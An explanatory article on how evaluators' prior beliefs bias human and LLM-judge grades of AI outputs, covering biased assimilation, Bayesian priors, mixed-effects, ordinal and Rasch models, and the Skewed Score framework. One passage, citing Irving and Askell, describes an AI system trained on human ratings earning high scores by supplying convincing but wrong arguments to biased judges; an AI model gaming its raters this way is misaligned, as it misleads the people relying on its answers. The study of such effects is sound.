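# How evaluators' beliefs affect their judgements of AI outputs

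## What it means for a judgement to depend on the evaluator's beliefs

Developers and researchers learn how well an AI system works by having an evaluator grade its outputs. The evaluator may be a person (a rater) or a language model prompted to score, compare or classify outputs (an LLM judge). Evaluators' existing opinions may affect the grades they give.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether the death penalty deters murder. The chatbot replies that the case for deterrence is weak, because states with the death penalty have murder rates similar to those of neighbouring states without it. Two raters with the same instructions score the reply for accuracy from 1 to 5. One opposes the death penalty and gives the reply a 4. The other supports the death penalty, thinks the comparison of neighbouring states is sloppy, and gives the reply a 2. How much of the two-point gap comes from what the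 raters already believed?

### How people and models grade AI outputs

An evaluator can score an output, pick the better of two answers to the same prompt (a pairwise choice), or give an output a harm label such as "toxic" or "safe". Companies and academics average scores to produce safety evaluations and turn pairwise choices into leaderboards, which rank models by how often their answers win.

Developers also use these grades to train models. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer then tunes the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The procedure assumes that raters have preferences about the answers, that the task captures those preferences, and that pooling the responses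 recovers the true signal where raters disagree. Raters' beliefs mostly affect the assumption about pooling. Pooling cancels errors that point in different directions, but if most raters share a belief, their errors point the same way, and the reward model learns that belief from the majority label.

### What a belief effect is, and what it is not

A belief effect is the difference between an evaluator's judgement of an output and the judgement she would have made of the same output had she believed something else. Nobody can observe both judgements, so researchers have to approximate the comparison. A gap between two raters with different beliefs can have several other causes.

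One possible explanation is leniency, an evaluator's tendency to score everything higher or lower, whatever the content. The rater who gave a 2 may give every reply a 2. A researcher can test this by showing both raters a second, equally well-argued reply that concludes the death penalty does deter. If the low scorer gives that reply a 2 as well, he is just harsh. If he gives it a 4, he is favouring the congenial answer, the one that agrees with his own view.

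Random error is another candidate, and it can come from tiredness, a misread sentence or an arbitrary choice between 3 and 4. It lowers reliability, the extent to which a result would repeat with other evaluators or on another occasion. When Ghafouri and colleagues dropped the most inconsistent raters from RLHF data, the majority harm label flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Removing purely random errors should have left the means roughly unchanged, so at least some of the apparent noise was systematic and would not average out in a large dataset.

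High reliability does not guarantee validity, which is how far a result measures what it is said to measure. A rater who marks down every answer favourable to gun control will do the same next month, and a panel of people who think like him will agree with him. Their grades will be consistent, but they will measure the answers' stance on gun control rather than their quality.

Knowledge is the hardest of these to separate from belief, because an evaluator also believes what she knows. A rater who has read the research on deterrence may mark the chatbot down because it got the research wrong. Looking at claims on both sides helps, because knowledge should make an evaluator more accurate both about claims that fit her views and about claims that don't, whereas a belief effect pushes grades toward one side whether or not the claim is true. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate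 Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, give an example from COVID-19. Someone can be right that masks protect people and still misjudge the true claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones.

### When a belief effect is an error

If the task is to grade accuracy, the two death-penalty raters cannot both be right, because the truth of an answer does not depend on who reads it. The same applies to argument quality, since whether a conclusion follows from the evidence does not depend on whether the reader likes it. But the disagreement does not show which rater is wrong. MacCoun (1998), in the psychology review *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, notes that a discrepancy between judges is weak evidence by itself, since both could be mistaken. Comparing their judgements with a known true answer gives stronger evidence. Without one, a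 researcher can run an experiment to test whether judges rely on a cue they should ignore, or ignore one they should use.

Offensiveness is different, because people's reactions are part of what the label is supposed to record. If members of a group find a phrase insulting and others do not, a researcher who "corrects" the difference removes what she meant to measure. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that raters may disagree because their values differ or because they read the instructions differently. For example, "helpful" can mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. A developer might reasonably keep and represent disagreements that come from values, but should rewrite the instructions when raters interpret them differently.

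Yes-or-no labels bring in values even when two raters agree on the facts. Each rater needs a threshold, the probability of harm above which she attaches the label, and MacCoun gives the standard formula from decision theory:

p* = u(FP) / [u(FN) + u(FP)]

Here u(FP) is how much the rater minds a false alarm and u(FN) is how much she minds a miss. A rater who minds both equally has a threshold of 0.5, and one who thinks a miss is four times as bad has a threshold of 0.2. If both consider an output 30% likely to cause harm, the first lets it pass and the second labels it harmful, though neither has misread anything. MacCoun calls the choice of threshold a policy decision. He says it can justify different categorical verdicts, but not different judgements of how strong the same evidence is.

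Some political differences in harm labels are unjustified. A rater who flags an insult to her own party but not the same insult to the other party has broken a rule that she would probably accept if asked, which is that identical insults should get the same label whichever party they target.

### Four kinds of belief

Researchers have studied four kinds of belief in evaluators, and the kinds differ a good deal in what they can show about cause.

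A measured belief is one that the evaluator reports in a survey. For example, Rahman and colleagues recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical views of COVID-19 and had them judge factual claims about the disease. The evaluators in such studies actually hold the beliefs being studied. But because beliefs are not randomly assigned, sceptics may also differ from other people in schooling, age or trust in institutions, and any of these might explain a difference in their judgements. Regression models can adjust only for the differences that researchers have recorded.

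Researchers can assign a belief to an LLM judge with a prompt that tells it what to believe or who to be. Rahman and colleagues did this too, in a second study whose LLM judges had personas built to resemble the human participants. Since the model and the output stay fixed and only the persona changes, it is easy to establish that the persona caused a change in the grade. But the personas combined COVID-19 beliefs with demographic details, so the change may not come from the belief. A model told to be a sceptic may also act out a caricature of one, and the experiment would then measure how the model follows instructions and reveal little about how sceptics grade.

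Experimenters cannot replace a person's convictions, but they can come close by instilling beliefs about invented topics. MacCoun describes a 1993 experiment in which Koehler instilled weak or strong beliefs about two fictitious issues. Participants then rated studies on those issues more favourably when the studies fitted their new beliefs, and the effect was larger for strong beliefs. Because the experimenter instilled the beliefs, the result is better evidence that beliefs affect judgements than any survey of existing opinions can give.

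A trained-in belief is a model's tendency, acquired in training, to treat a claim as true or good. This definition applies whether or not models have convictions in the human sense. Comparing LLM judges from two developers gives weak evidence about such beliefs, because the models also differ in size, data and much else. A cleaner design is to train two copies of one model on data that differ only in the belief at issue, then have both grade the same outputs.

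Finally, a researcher can induce a belief with an expectation cue, which is information about an output's source or quality that the evaluator gets before judging, such as a line stating that an expert wrote the text. Researchers can assign cues at random to people as easily as to models, so they can be confident that the cue caused the change in judgement. Random assignment doesn't show whether the cue worked through a belief, because a rater who hears that a text came from an AI system may expect less of it, or may just read it more carefully.

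### The 1979 experiment

People suspected that opinions affect how evidence is judged long before language models existed. MacCoun credits Mahoney (1977) with the earliest rigorous experiment on this. Mahoney gave experts in behaviour modification one of five versions of a manuscript, with identical methods but different results. The experts rated the methods more favourably when the results supported their views. Those who got results that contradicted their views were also more likely to catch a small typographical mistake that had been left in the manuscript by accident.

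Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, ran the famous version of this experiment, which Guess and Coppock (2020) describe in detail in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*. The experimenters surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and kept 48 with strong, consistent opinions on capital punishment, 24 in favour and 24 against. Each student read about two invented studies, one concluding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. One study compared murder rates across states, and the other within states before and after they adopted the death penalty. The experimenters swapped the methods for half of the students, so that neither conclusion always came with the same method. For each study, students first read only the result, then a description of the method and criticisms of it. They then rated how well the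 researchers had done the study and how convincing it was, from −8 to 8.

| Mean rating | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| How well done: study finding deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| How well done: study finding no deterrence | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| Difference | 3.1 | −1.8 |
| How convincing: study finding deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| How convincing: study finding no deterrence | −1.8 | 0.1 |
| Difference | 3.2 | −2.2 |

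Both groups preferred the study that agreed with them, a pattern that Lord and colleagues called biased assimilation. The table also shows why leniency needs separate treatment. Opponents graded more harshly overall, with quality ratings that averaged −1.2 over the two studies, compared with almost zero for supporters. Subtracting one study's rating from the other's within each group removes this difference in leniency. The groups' preferences still differ by 4.9 points (3.1 plus 1.8) on a scale that spans 16 points.

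Lord and colleagues also claimed that reading mixed evidence drives the two sides further apart, but later studies have cast doubt on this. Guess and Coppock repeated the procedure with 118 people online in 2014 and got very similar quality ratings, with differences of 3.2 and −2.8. But the original design had no control group, and when Guess and Coppock randomly varied how much evidence people saw for each side, supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that real polarisation does occur, but infrequently. This dispute matters less for grading AI outputs, because grading uses the ratings themselves, and a person can learn something from a study and still rate it poorly.

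The choice of participants matters more. MacCoun reports that biased assimilation is robust among people with extreme attitudes but hard to replicate among moderates. Lord and colleagues kept fewer than a third of the students they surveyed, selecting those with strong opinions. Raters who weren't selected this way should show an effect much smaller than 4.9 points.

### Biased readers and rational readers

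The students did not necessarily want the other side's study to be bad. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) distinguishes accuracy goals from directional goals, a distinction researchers still use. A person with an accuracy goal uses the ways of reasoning she considers most appropriate, while a person with a directional goal uses those most likely to produce the conclusion she wants. Even with a directional goal, she can't believe whatever she likes, because she has to be able to construct a justification that seems reasonable. If Kunda is right, directional goals should affect judgements most where the evidence is ambiguous or the grading scale is vague.

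The trouble is that someone with no directional goal at all can produce the same ratings. In the Bayesian account, which MacCoun sets out, a reader's confidence in a hypothesis after seeing data depends on how strongly the data favour it and on her prior, the probability she gave it beforehand:

p(H|D) = [p(D|H) / p(D)] × p(H)

Two readers with different priors can therefore defensibly draw different conclusions from the same data. Priors can also change how a reader judges the study itself. Suppose that half of all studies are sound, and that a sound study reports the truth 90% of the time and a flawed one 50% of the time. A study reports that the death penalty does not deter crime. A reader who was 90% sure that it does would expect that result from a sound study only 18% of the time (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9), and from a flawed one 50% of the time. By Bayes' rule, her probability that the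 study is sound drops from 50% to 26%. For a reader who was 90% sure of the opposite, it rises to 62%. This disagreement about the study's quality comes from their priors and involves no wishful thinking.

A surprising result may be a reason to suspect a hidden flaw, but this defence doesn't cover the students in 1979 who disagreed about visible features of a study. MacCoun quotes one supporter of the death penalty who praised the cross-state study for its "carefully selected group of states" when it found deterrence. Another supporter, who saw the same design with the opposite result, complained of "too many flaws in the picking of the states". MacCoun thinks much of the research locates the bias in how people weigh the evidence, whatever their priors.

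In a 1984 follow-up, Lord and others found that they could remove the effect by asking people how they would have rated the study if its results had come out the other way, but not by telling them to be unbiased. Lord took this to mean that the effect comes from people's habits of thought rather than from what they want to be true, though MacCoun doubts that what removes the effect can show what causes it.

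Evaluators' motives don't change whether a belief effect exists. If a leaderboard's rankings change when the raters change, its users have a problem whatever the raters' motives. Motives matter more for how to correct the effect, since better information might help an honest evaluator with a poor prior but would probably do less for one who is defending a conclusion.

The theory of human motivated reasoning may not apply to LLM judges. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the materials of four studies of political reasoning, including the cues meant to induce accuracy or directional goals, but no persona. They take their account of these two goals from Kunda and from Druckman and McGrath (2019). No model's average responses showed a strong positive correlation with the human ones. Several models declined to answer so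 often that Pate and colleagues left them out of some comparisons, and most of the ten were small or are now old, so the result may not hold for current systems. It is still a reason not to attribute human motives to an LLM judge whose grades lean one way.

### Human judges as part of the system

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, examine what fallible human judges mean for AI safety. They consider an approach that asks people many questions about what they want, trains a model on the answers, and optimises an AI system against that model. People's answers are unreliable because they have biases, they lack expertise, and some questions take more thought than anyone can give them. If the answers were reliable, all the remaining uncertainty would be about machine learning.

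Such errors do more damage in training than in an opinion poll, because the system adapts to them. Irving and Askell point out that an AI system trained on human judgements may have no standard of truth other than which answers people rate best. If its judges accept weak evidence for conclusions they like, the system can earn high ratings by supplying that evidence. Irving and Askell worry about this particularly in debate between AI systems, where a judge with enough confirmation bias would reward convincing but wrong arguments.

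Irving and Askell therefore called for experiments on the judges, designed by people with training in psychology and related fields. AI systems of the time could not hold a real debate, so people would debate in their place. To measure success, experimenters would begin with questions whose answers they knew and the judges did not. This works for questions of fact, but Irving and Askell expected people to keep disagreeing about questions of value even with unlimited knowledge and time to think, so those questions may have no correct answer to check against.

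A researcher who has no correct grade for an AI answer can still test whether the grade changes with something that should not affect it. Bertrand and Mullainathan ran a similar test on employers. They sent out about 5,000 résumés, randomly assigning each a white-sounding or an African American-sounding name, and found that the name affected the chance of a reply. Nobody knows which applicants deserved a call, but most people would agree that the name should not have mattered.

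## How experiments and statistical models isolate a belief effect

The résumé experiment assigned names to applications at random, so the applicants' qualifications could not explain the difference in replies. Researchers who study evaluators can rarely do the same, because they cannot randomly assign people's politics. They randomise what they can, such as which answers a rater sees or what she hears about the answers' source, and use statistical models to account for the factors they cannot randomise.

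### From comparing raters to randomising beliefs

The simplest design groups existing ratings by the raters' stated beliefs. Suppose users of a chatbot leaderboard fill in a political survey, and conservatives score one model lower than liberals do. The conservatives may dislike the model's politics, but they may also be harsher raters, know more about the topics, or have asked harder questions and received worse answers.

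In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLM judges favour their own work. This is an effect of authorship rather than belief, but measuring it raises the same problem. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story ideas from a list of 200. The same ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7, with no label showing which model had made them. Seven of the ten scored their own selections higher on average than the other models' selections, and Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points. But nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best, so the higher scores it gave them may have been accurate.

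A researcher can rule out differences in exposure by assigning answers to raters at random. Conservatives and liberals then grade the same mix, and if every rater grades answers from both sides, the researcher can subtract out each rater's leniency. But the answers may differ in more than their politics. Suppose the liberal answers cite more statistics, and the liberal raters have more schooling and like statistics. Those raters would prefer the liberal answers even if politics made no difference to them.

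Minimal pairs isolate the effect of one feature by changing only that feature. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied this method to LLM judges that can read images. They kept the image, the question and the proposed answer fixed, and varied only the explanation given with the answer. A plausible explanation made the judges accept more answers, including wrong ones. To test whether any extra text would have the same effect, they also tried generic filler and explanations borrowed from other questions. Both made the judges slightly or much more likely to reject the answer, so the effect seems to depend on what the explanation says.

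Minimal pairs about politics are harder to write. "Immigration lowers wages" and "immigration raises wages" differ by only one word, but they also differ in whether they are true. Raters who see both versions of a sentence may guess the study's purpose and grade them alike, so it is safer to show each rater only one. Even with perfect pairs, researchers don't assign raters' beliefs, so a difference in age or schooling could explain why two groups react differently to the same change of wording.

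Only randomising the belief or the cue itself rules out other causes of a difference in judgements. Koehler randomised beliefs by instilling them about fictitious issues, and researchers can assign beliefs to LLM judges through prompts. Chae and colleagues randomised labels in a second experiment. They took selections that a judge had scored about equally and showed it each one under two labels, "your own selection" and "another language model", regardless of who had made it. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points on average, while the true source made almost no difference (0.02 points). Because the same selections appeared under both labels, their quality cannot explain the result.

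The label may affect scores because the judge thinks better of work it believes is its own, or because it treats the label as a hint about what score to give. When Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, the "own" label raised scores for novelty but lowered them for feasibility, so the judge does not simply become more generous. LLM judges often see no such label in ordinary use, so this kind of experiment can establish a cause without showing how much it matters in practice.

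### A worked example with two groups

In a hypothetical example of what researchers look for in the ratings, answer X agrees with the views of group A and answer Y with those of group B. Both groups rate both answers on the same scale.

| Invented mean ratings | Answer X | Answer Y | Average | X minus Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 5.2 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| Group B | 4.6 | 5.0 | 4.8 | −0.4 |

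Group A prefers X by 0.8 points and group B prefers Y by 0.4, so their preferences differ by 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2 points. Statisticians call this difference an interaction, because the effect of the answer on the rating depends on the group. A researcher who compared only the group means would find no effect of belief, since both groups average 4.8. Any leniency that applies equally to both answers cancels out of the interaction.

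How much of the 1.2 is group A's doing? Suppose X is really better than Y by q points, group A favours X by a extra points, and group B favours Y by b extra points. Then:

q + a = 0.8

q − b = −0.4

There are three unknowns but only two equations, so the averages can't determine a, b and q. If the two groups are equally biased, a and b are both 0.6 and the quality gap q is 0.2. If X is really 0.8 points better, group A is fair and group B has a bias of 1.2. If Y is really 0.4 points better, group B is fair and group A has a bias of 1.2. All three cases produce the same table, and more raters would not help distinguish them, because they would only make the four averages more precise.

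Comparing LLM judges with one another also fails to reveal a bias they all share. *CyclicJudge* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce judge bias, measures each judge's bias relative to the panel's average, so that the biases sum to zero. Any bias the whole panel shares therefore becomes part of the score. To find out who is biased, a researcher needs something other than ratings, such as a known correct answer or a control group without the belief. Moderates are not a neutral substitute because they also hold opinions.

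### The matching regression model

A real study needs many raters and many answers on each side, since with only X and Y nobody could separate their politics from everything else about them. A mixed-effects model, a regression that also estimates how much individual raters and items vary around the average, extends the two-group calculation to such data:

score = β0 + β1·belief + β2·stance + β3·belief·stance + u + v·stance + w + z·belief + error

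Here belief is +½ for raters in group A and −½ for raters in group B, and stance is +½ for answers on A's side and −½ for answers on B's.

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| β0 | The average score |
| β1 | How much more lenient group A is than group B overall |
| β2 | How much higher A-side answers score than B-side answers, averaging the two groups |
| β3 | How much more group A prefers A-side answers than group B does |
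| u | Each rater's own leniency |
| v | How far each rater's preference for A-side answers departs from her group's |
| w | How well each answer scores compared with others on its side |
| z | How much more or less than usual each answer divides the groups |
| error | Whatever remains, such as tiredness or a misread sentence |

For the invented ratings above, β0 is 4.8, β1 is 0, β2 is 0.2 and β3 is 1.2. Group A's rating of X is therefore 4.8 + 0.2 × ½ + 1.2 × ¼ = 5.2. The coefficient β3 measures the belief effect. A researcher can add age, schooling or answer length to the model. To rule out schooling as an explanation for β3, however, she has to add its interaction with stance, because adding schooling alone only adjusts for educated raters being harsher or more lenient in general.

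The four lettered terms are random effects. The model treats raters as a sample from a larger population and estimates how widely that population varies. Many studies include only u and w, which allow for some raters being harsher and some answers being better than others. The random slopes, v and z, matter just as much for a belief effect. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) uses random slopes for judges, so each judge can weight the features of a published paper differently.

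### Why a thousand ratings may be worth twenty

Raters usually grade many answers each, and their ratings are not independent. In another invented study, 10 raters in each group all grade the same 50 answers, 25 from each side. Raters' preferences for A-side answers vary around their group's average with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and each rating has random error with a standard deviation of 1 point.

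If the researcher treats the 1,000 ratings as independent, the standard error of the interaction is about 0.14. The correct standard error is about 0.38, because the ratings come from only 20 people, whose preferences could differ. An interaction of 0.4 would look like strong evidence with the incorrect standard error (2.9 standard errors from zero) but could easily be chance with the correct one (1.1). Doubling the number of answers each person rates would reduce the incorrect standard error to 0.10 but the correct one only to 0.37.

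Chae and colleagues' data show how much random slopes can matter. Their first model had random effects for each judge's leniency and for the quality of the selections, but no random slopes. It estimated that judges favoured their own selections by 0.18 points (95% interval 0.13 to 0.23). That interval is narrow given that there were only ten judges, whose individual gaps ranged from −0.90 to +1.09. A rough calculation from those gaps gives a standard error of about 0.2, which is larger than the effect. Some of the spread reflects real differences in quality, but when Chae and colleagues added a random slope for each judge, they also found no significant self-preference.

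The evidence for an effect of the labels is much stronger. All ten judges gave scores 0.19 to 0.65 points higher under the "own" label, and the same rough calculation gives a standard error of only 0.05.

Some developers already account for repeated ratings. *LearnLM* (2024), on adapting Google's Gemini models for teaching, uses hierarchical regressions because each expert assessed each system several times. This practice is far from universal. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* reports that ignoring such groupings can produce spurious differences between AI models.

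Items need random effects for the same reason. A researcher who tests 50 answers about politics usually wants to draw conclusions about political answers in general. Wolsiefer, writing about psychological tests, explains that if an analysis ignores variation between stimuli, its conclusions apply to new participants only when they see the same stimuli. A different set of comparable stimuli may give a different result.

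A researcher could find a large effect or almost none depending on which items she picks. *AMEL* (2026) studied how earlier messages in a conversation sway LLM judges. Differences between items accounted for 6.6% of the variance in the bias it measured, compared with 2.6% for differences between the 12 models. A conversation history saturated with "yes" shifted judgements of ambiguous items by 0.200 on the study's bias scale, but shifted judgements of clearly negative items by only 0.004 (0.200 − 0.196).

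### Rating scales are not rulers

The regression above treats a rating like a length, so that going from 3 to 4 means the same as going from 4 to 5. Raters may not use the scale that way. An ordinal model assumes only that the categories come in order. It places each answer on an unobserved continuous scale, at a position φ that depends on the same terms as before, and estimates the cutpoints that divide this scale into categories:

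logit P(score ≤ j) = c_j − φ

Here logit is the logarithm of the odds, and c_j is the cutpoint between score j and the next score up.

This matters for belief effects because the ends of a scale can create an interaction where there is no bias. Take a five-point scale with cutpoints at −2, −1, 1 and 2, and suppose that group A is more lenient than group B by one unit on the underlying scale for every answer. For a middling answer at φ = 0, this leniency raises the average rating from 3.0 to 3.6. For a very good answer at φ = 3, it raises the average only from 4.6 to 4.8, because most raters already give the answer a 5. If the good answers are on B's side and the middling ones on A's, an ordinary regression will make group A appear to favour its own side by more than a third of a point. With the ordinal model, the estimated interaction would correctly be zero.

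Ordinal models can also reveal that a scale is not working. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, asked nine LLMs to rate social media comments on ten questions about hatefulness, most with five possible responses. A comment should have to be more hateful to receive "strongly agree" than "agree". But for the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the estimated thresholds between responses were out of order. The LLMs still agreed well with each other on the violence question (0.758 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so checking agreement alone would not have revealed the problem.

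### The "Skewed Score" framework

*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, combines these ideas into a framework for evaluating AI models and their graders at the same time. The framework fits one regression to all the grades, with terms for who did the grading and which model wrote the answer. Researchers usually work in two steps, first checking an LLM judge against human grades and then using the judge to compare models.

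Dubois and colleagues use Bayesian generalised linear models for their regressions. These models can handle ordered scores, yes-or-no outcomes or pairwise choices with the same structure. The researcher starts with a prior distribution for each coefficient, which describes the values she considers plausible before seeing the data, and updates it with the data to get a range of plausible values for each effect. Dubois and colleagues treat a 95% credible interval that excludes zero as strong evidence of an effect.

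They explain the framework through a fictional researcher called Florence, who has graded 100 AI answers from 1 to 10 and wants to hand the job to an LLM judge. The first model is an ordinal regression with a single predictor:

φ = β0 + β1·grader

The grader variable is +1 for the LLM judge and −1 for Florence, so the gap between them is twice β1. The estimated gap is negative and its interval excludes zero, so the judge grades more harshly than Florence. She could rewrite the judge's instructions or bear the difference in mind.

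Suppose the 100 answers come from 50 questions, each answered once by LLM A and once by LLM B. Florence adds a second term to her model to indicate which LLM wrote each answer. She finds that the judge is still harsh, and that LLM A scores higher than LLM B after accounting for this. She can therefore choose LLM A despite the judge's bias, as long as the judge is equally harsh to both.

To check whether LLM judges favour LLMs from their own family, Florence adds a second judge, so that each judge comes from the same family as one of the two LLMs being graded. She also adds a term to the statistical model for every combination of grader and LLM. The estimates suggest that judges may favour LLMs from their own family, though some of the credible intervals overlap and Dubois and colleagues say more data would be needed to be sure.

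This is the part of the framework that can find belief effects. None of the examples involves a grader's beliefs, but a researcher could replace the judge's family with the rater's belief, and the LLM with the answer's stance. Comparing individual estimates is risky, because the model has separate terms for the graders, the LLMs and every combination of the two. Many different splits among the three kinds of term would fit the data equally well, and the choice between them depends only on the priors. It is safer to calculate how much more judge A prefers LLM A to LLM B than judge B does. The grader and LLM terms cancel out of that quantity, just as leniency cancelled out of the 1.2 above. Like the 1.2, it can't show which judge is being unfair.

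Florence also looks at why her graders disagree. In this example, their Krippendorff's alpha is below zero, which means they agree less than they would by chance. When she subtracts each grader's estimated leniency and simulates the scores again, agreement is much higher, so most of the disagreement came from some graders being harsher than others. Disagreement caused by the graders' politics would have remained after leniency was removed.

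With several human graders and several LLM judges, the framework can estimate an average for each type of grader and how far each grader departs from it. Estimates for graders with few ratings move towards the average for their type, which is called partial pooling. For pairwise choices, the model predicts which answer wins, and can include the difference in length between the two answers to test whether graders prefer longer ones. It estimates each pair of LLMs separately, so it can detect cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The Bradley–Terry model behind many leaderboards, and the Bradley–Terry–Davidson version that allows ties, cannot represent such cycles because they give each LLM a single strength.

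Dubois and colleagues also suggest a way to show that a bias is too small to matter. The researcher chooses a negligible range around zero, commonly −0.18 to 0.18 in log-odds, and checks whether the whole credible interval falls inside it. This check would be useful to anyone who wants to claim that raters' beliefs make no difference, because an interval that includes both zero and large effects doesn't support that claim.

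All of the data in *Skewed Score* are simulated. The examples show that the models can find a bias in data that fit their assumptions, but not how biased real graders are or whether real ratings fit those assumptions. In the example with grader types, the simulated graders were not grouped by type, and the more complicated model predicted the data no better than the simple one. Dubois and colleagues used the more complicated one to demonstrate the method, but say that researchers should normally prefer the simpler model in such cases.

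The framework's software comes from an earlier project at the institute, which Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) describe in *HiBayES*. They designed it for AI evaluations with nested data, such as several attempts at each question and several questions in each subject, and say that it gives stable estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. With so little data, the priors can strongly affect the estimates, so a researcher should check whether different priors change them.

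Bayesian methods are not essential. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents a frequentist toolkit for the same kind of work, and argues that the greater danger is reporting no uncertainty or running statistics on uncorrected LLM scores. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also recommends explicit statistical models for AI benchmarks.

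### When one question works differently for two groups

Exam designers have a related problem. A maths question about batting averages may be harder for students who have never watched baseball than for equally able students who have. This is an example of differential item functioning, in which people of equal ability from two groups have different chances of answering an item correctly. The equivalent with raters is an answer or a survey question that two groups grade differently even after the researcher has allowed for how lenient each group is overall. The mixed-effects model represents this difference with z.

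Exam designers often look for it with Rasch models. In the simplest version, which *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) sets out, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. Sachdeva and Boudol use a version with more parts, which compares each response k with the one just below it:

log [p(k) / p(k−1)] = θ − δ − α − τ_k

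Here θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how much hatefulness it takes to say yes to the question, α is how reluctant the rater is to choose the more hateful response, and τ_k is the threshold for that response. A researcher can add a term for a combination such as one rater and comments about one group. If the term is not zero, the rater applies a different standard to those comments, which is called differential rater functioning.

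Sachdeva and Boudol used existing ratings from thousands of people to set fixed values for the hatefulness of each comment and the difficulty of each question, then placed nine LLMs on the same scale. All nine were more likely than the median human rater to call comments hateful. They then added a term for each pairing of an LLM with one of 14 targeted groups, and 82 of the 126 terms were significant. Every LLM was more likely to flag comments about Muslims than its general leniency would predict, and most were less likely than predicted to flag comments about gay people.

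These results don't show that the LLMs are wrong, because the scale comes from human raters. If those raters were too tolerant of hatred against Muslims, an LLM that judged every comment correctly would appear biased. Differential item functioning is also measured relative to the other questions in a survey, so if every question leans the same way, the statistical model will count the lean as leniency and flag none of them.

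### Separating discrimination from threshold

When the researcher knows which answers are correct, she can ask whether a belief makes an evaluator worse at telling right from wrong, or just readier to say yes. Signal detection theory separates the two. Let H be the share of correct answers that the evaluator accepts and F the share of wrong answers that she accepts. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

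The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1). d′ measures discrimination between right and wrong answers, and is zero for an evaluator who accepts both equally often. c measures the threshold for acceptance, and a lower c means the evaluator accepts more answers, both right and wrong.

Cai and colleagues used these measures to find out how plausible explanations mislead LLM judges. Without an explanation, their 14 judges accepted 76.7% of correct answers and 57.6% of wrong ones on average. With a plain explanation, they accepted 87.4% and 70.3%. Calculated from these averages, d′ barely changes, from 0.54 to 0.61, but c falls from −0.46 to −0.84. When Cai and colleagues calculated the changes for each judge and averaged them, they also found a clear shift towards acceptance and no clear change in discrimination.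 Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, because the judges' improvement on correct answers offset most of their extra mistakes on wrong ones.

A researcher could apply the same method to beliefs by calculating d′ and c separately for congenial and uncongenial claims. If a rater accepts congenial claims more readily whether or not they are true, c will be lower for those claims. If she checks uncongenial claims more carefully, d′ will be higher for the uncongenial ones. She may have a lower c for congenial claims because she has decided to demand less evidence for them, or because they may all look somewhat more convincing to her. Both would produce exactly the same acceptance rates.

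### Planning for a small interaction

Detecting an interaction takes much more data than detecting a simple difference. A researcher comparing two conditions splits her ratings in half, but to estimate an interaction she splits them into quarters and takes a difference of differences, which doubles the standard error if the ratings are independent. So she needs four times as many ratings to detect an interaction of the same size, and sixteen times as many to detect an interaction half that size. Showing every rater both kinds of answer helps, because each rater's leniency then cancels out.

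She also needs to decide whether to recruit more raters or write more answers. The invented study has 10 raters per group, and it would need about 70 per group for an 80% chance of detecting a true interaction of 0.4. But suppose the difference between the groups also varied from answer to answer, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. With 25 answers on each side, the chance of detecting the effect would then never rise much above 65%, however many raters she recruited. *Experiments with more than one random factor* provides methods for calculating power in designs like this, where participants and items both vary.

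Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they collect data, matters because they have many choices to make in the analysis, such as where to divide conservatives from liberals, which answers count as congenial, which raters to exclude and which random effects to include. Chae and colleagues' estimate of self-preference fell from 0.18 to 0.003 when they excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same few scores. Their reason was sensible, and the model with random slopes pointed the same way without excluding any judges. Still, a researcher who hoped to find self-preference could have stopped at the first estimate. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of how LLMs grade essays, is one study of LLM judges that has a preregistered plan.

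The plan should also name the main test, because running many tests raises the risk of a false positive. Testing for a belief effect on 20 political topics at the usual 5% level gives a 64% chance of at least one false positive if the tests are independent and belief has no effect on any topic. Holm's correction reduces this risk by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Chae and colleagues applied it to their ten judges, and five of the gaps remained significant, three in favour of the judge's own selections and two against. If none of Sachdeva and Boudol's 126 terms had a real effect, about six would be significant at the 5% level by chance. They found 82, though any single result still deserves some caution.

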